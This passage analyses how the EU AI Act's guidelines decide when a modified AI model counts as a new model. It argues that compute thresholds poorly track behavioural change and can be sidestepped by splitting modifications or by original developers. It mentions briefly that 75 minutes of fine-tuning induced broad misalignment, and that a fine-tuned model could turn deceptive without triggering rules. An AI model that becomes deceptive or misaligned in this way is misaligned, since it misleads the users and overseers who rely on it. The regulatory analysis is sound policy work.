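The amount of training computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning runs of 75 minutes on an H100 were enough to induce broad misalignment. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16 bits, so a run of that length uses at most about $4.5\times10^{18}$ operations, less than one seven-thousandth of the lower fixed limit. Quantizing or merging a model takes almost no training computation, and the guidelines' paragraphs on modification don't mention merging.

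Llemma, by contrast, would have exceeded the one-third threshold if computation grows in proportion to tokens, because its extra training used 37.5% as many tokens as Llama 2's original training. It could plausibly count as a new model, since its developers were building a specialist in mathematics. The threshold may therefore be a reasonable sign of changed capabilities, but a certificate about data or safety could stop holding long before a modification reached it.

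Companies might also stay below the threshold by splitting a modification into several smaller ones. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. Four rounds of fine-tuning at 10% each would exceed the one-third threshold only if they are counted together.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. Its later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025), and never creates a new model. Under this reading, the Maverick version that Meta gave to LMArena and the one it released to the public would be one model if both came from the same large pre-training run. The same would hold for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. A certificate for one checkpoint would still provide no evidence about the other.

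It can even be unclear who modified a model, as when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service without holding the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually and treat control over the weights as an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, no change, however large, creates a new model.

The AI Act also has a trigger based on use, which applies to AI systems rather than the models inside them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) explains that a company may become a system's new provider if its modification makes the system high-risk. This can happen when someone repurposes a low-risk system for a high-risk area, and there is no minimum amount of computation. The rule would apply if a company started using a customer-service model to screen job applicants, but not if fine-tuning made the model deceptive while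 it was still answering customers.
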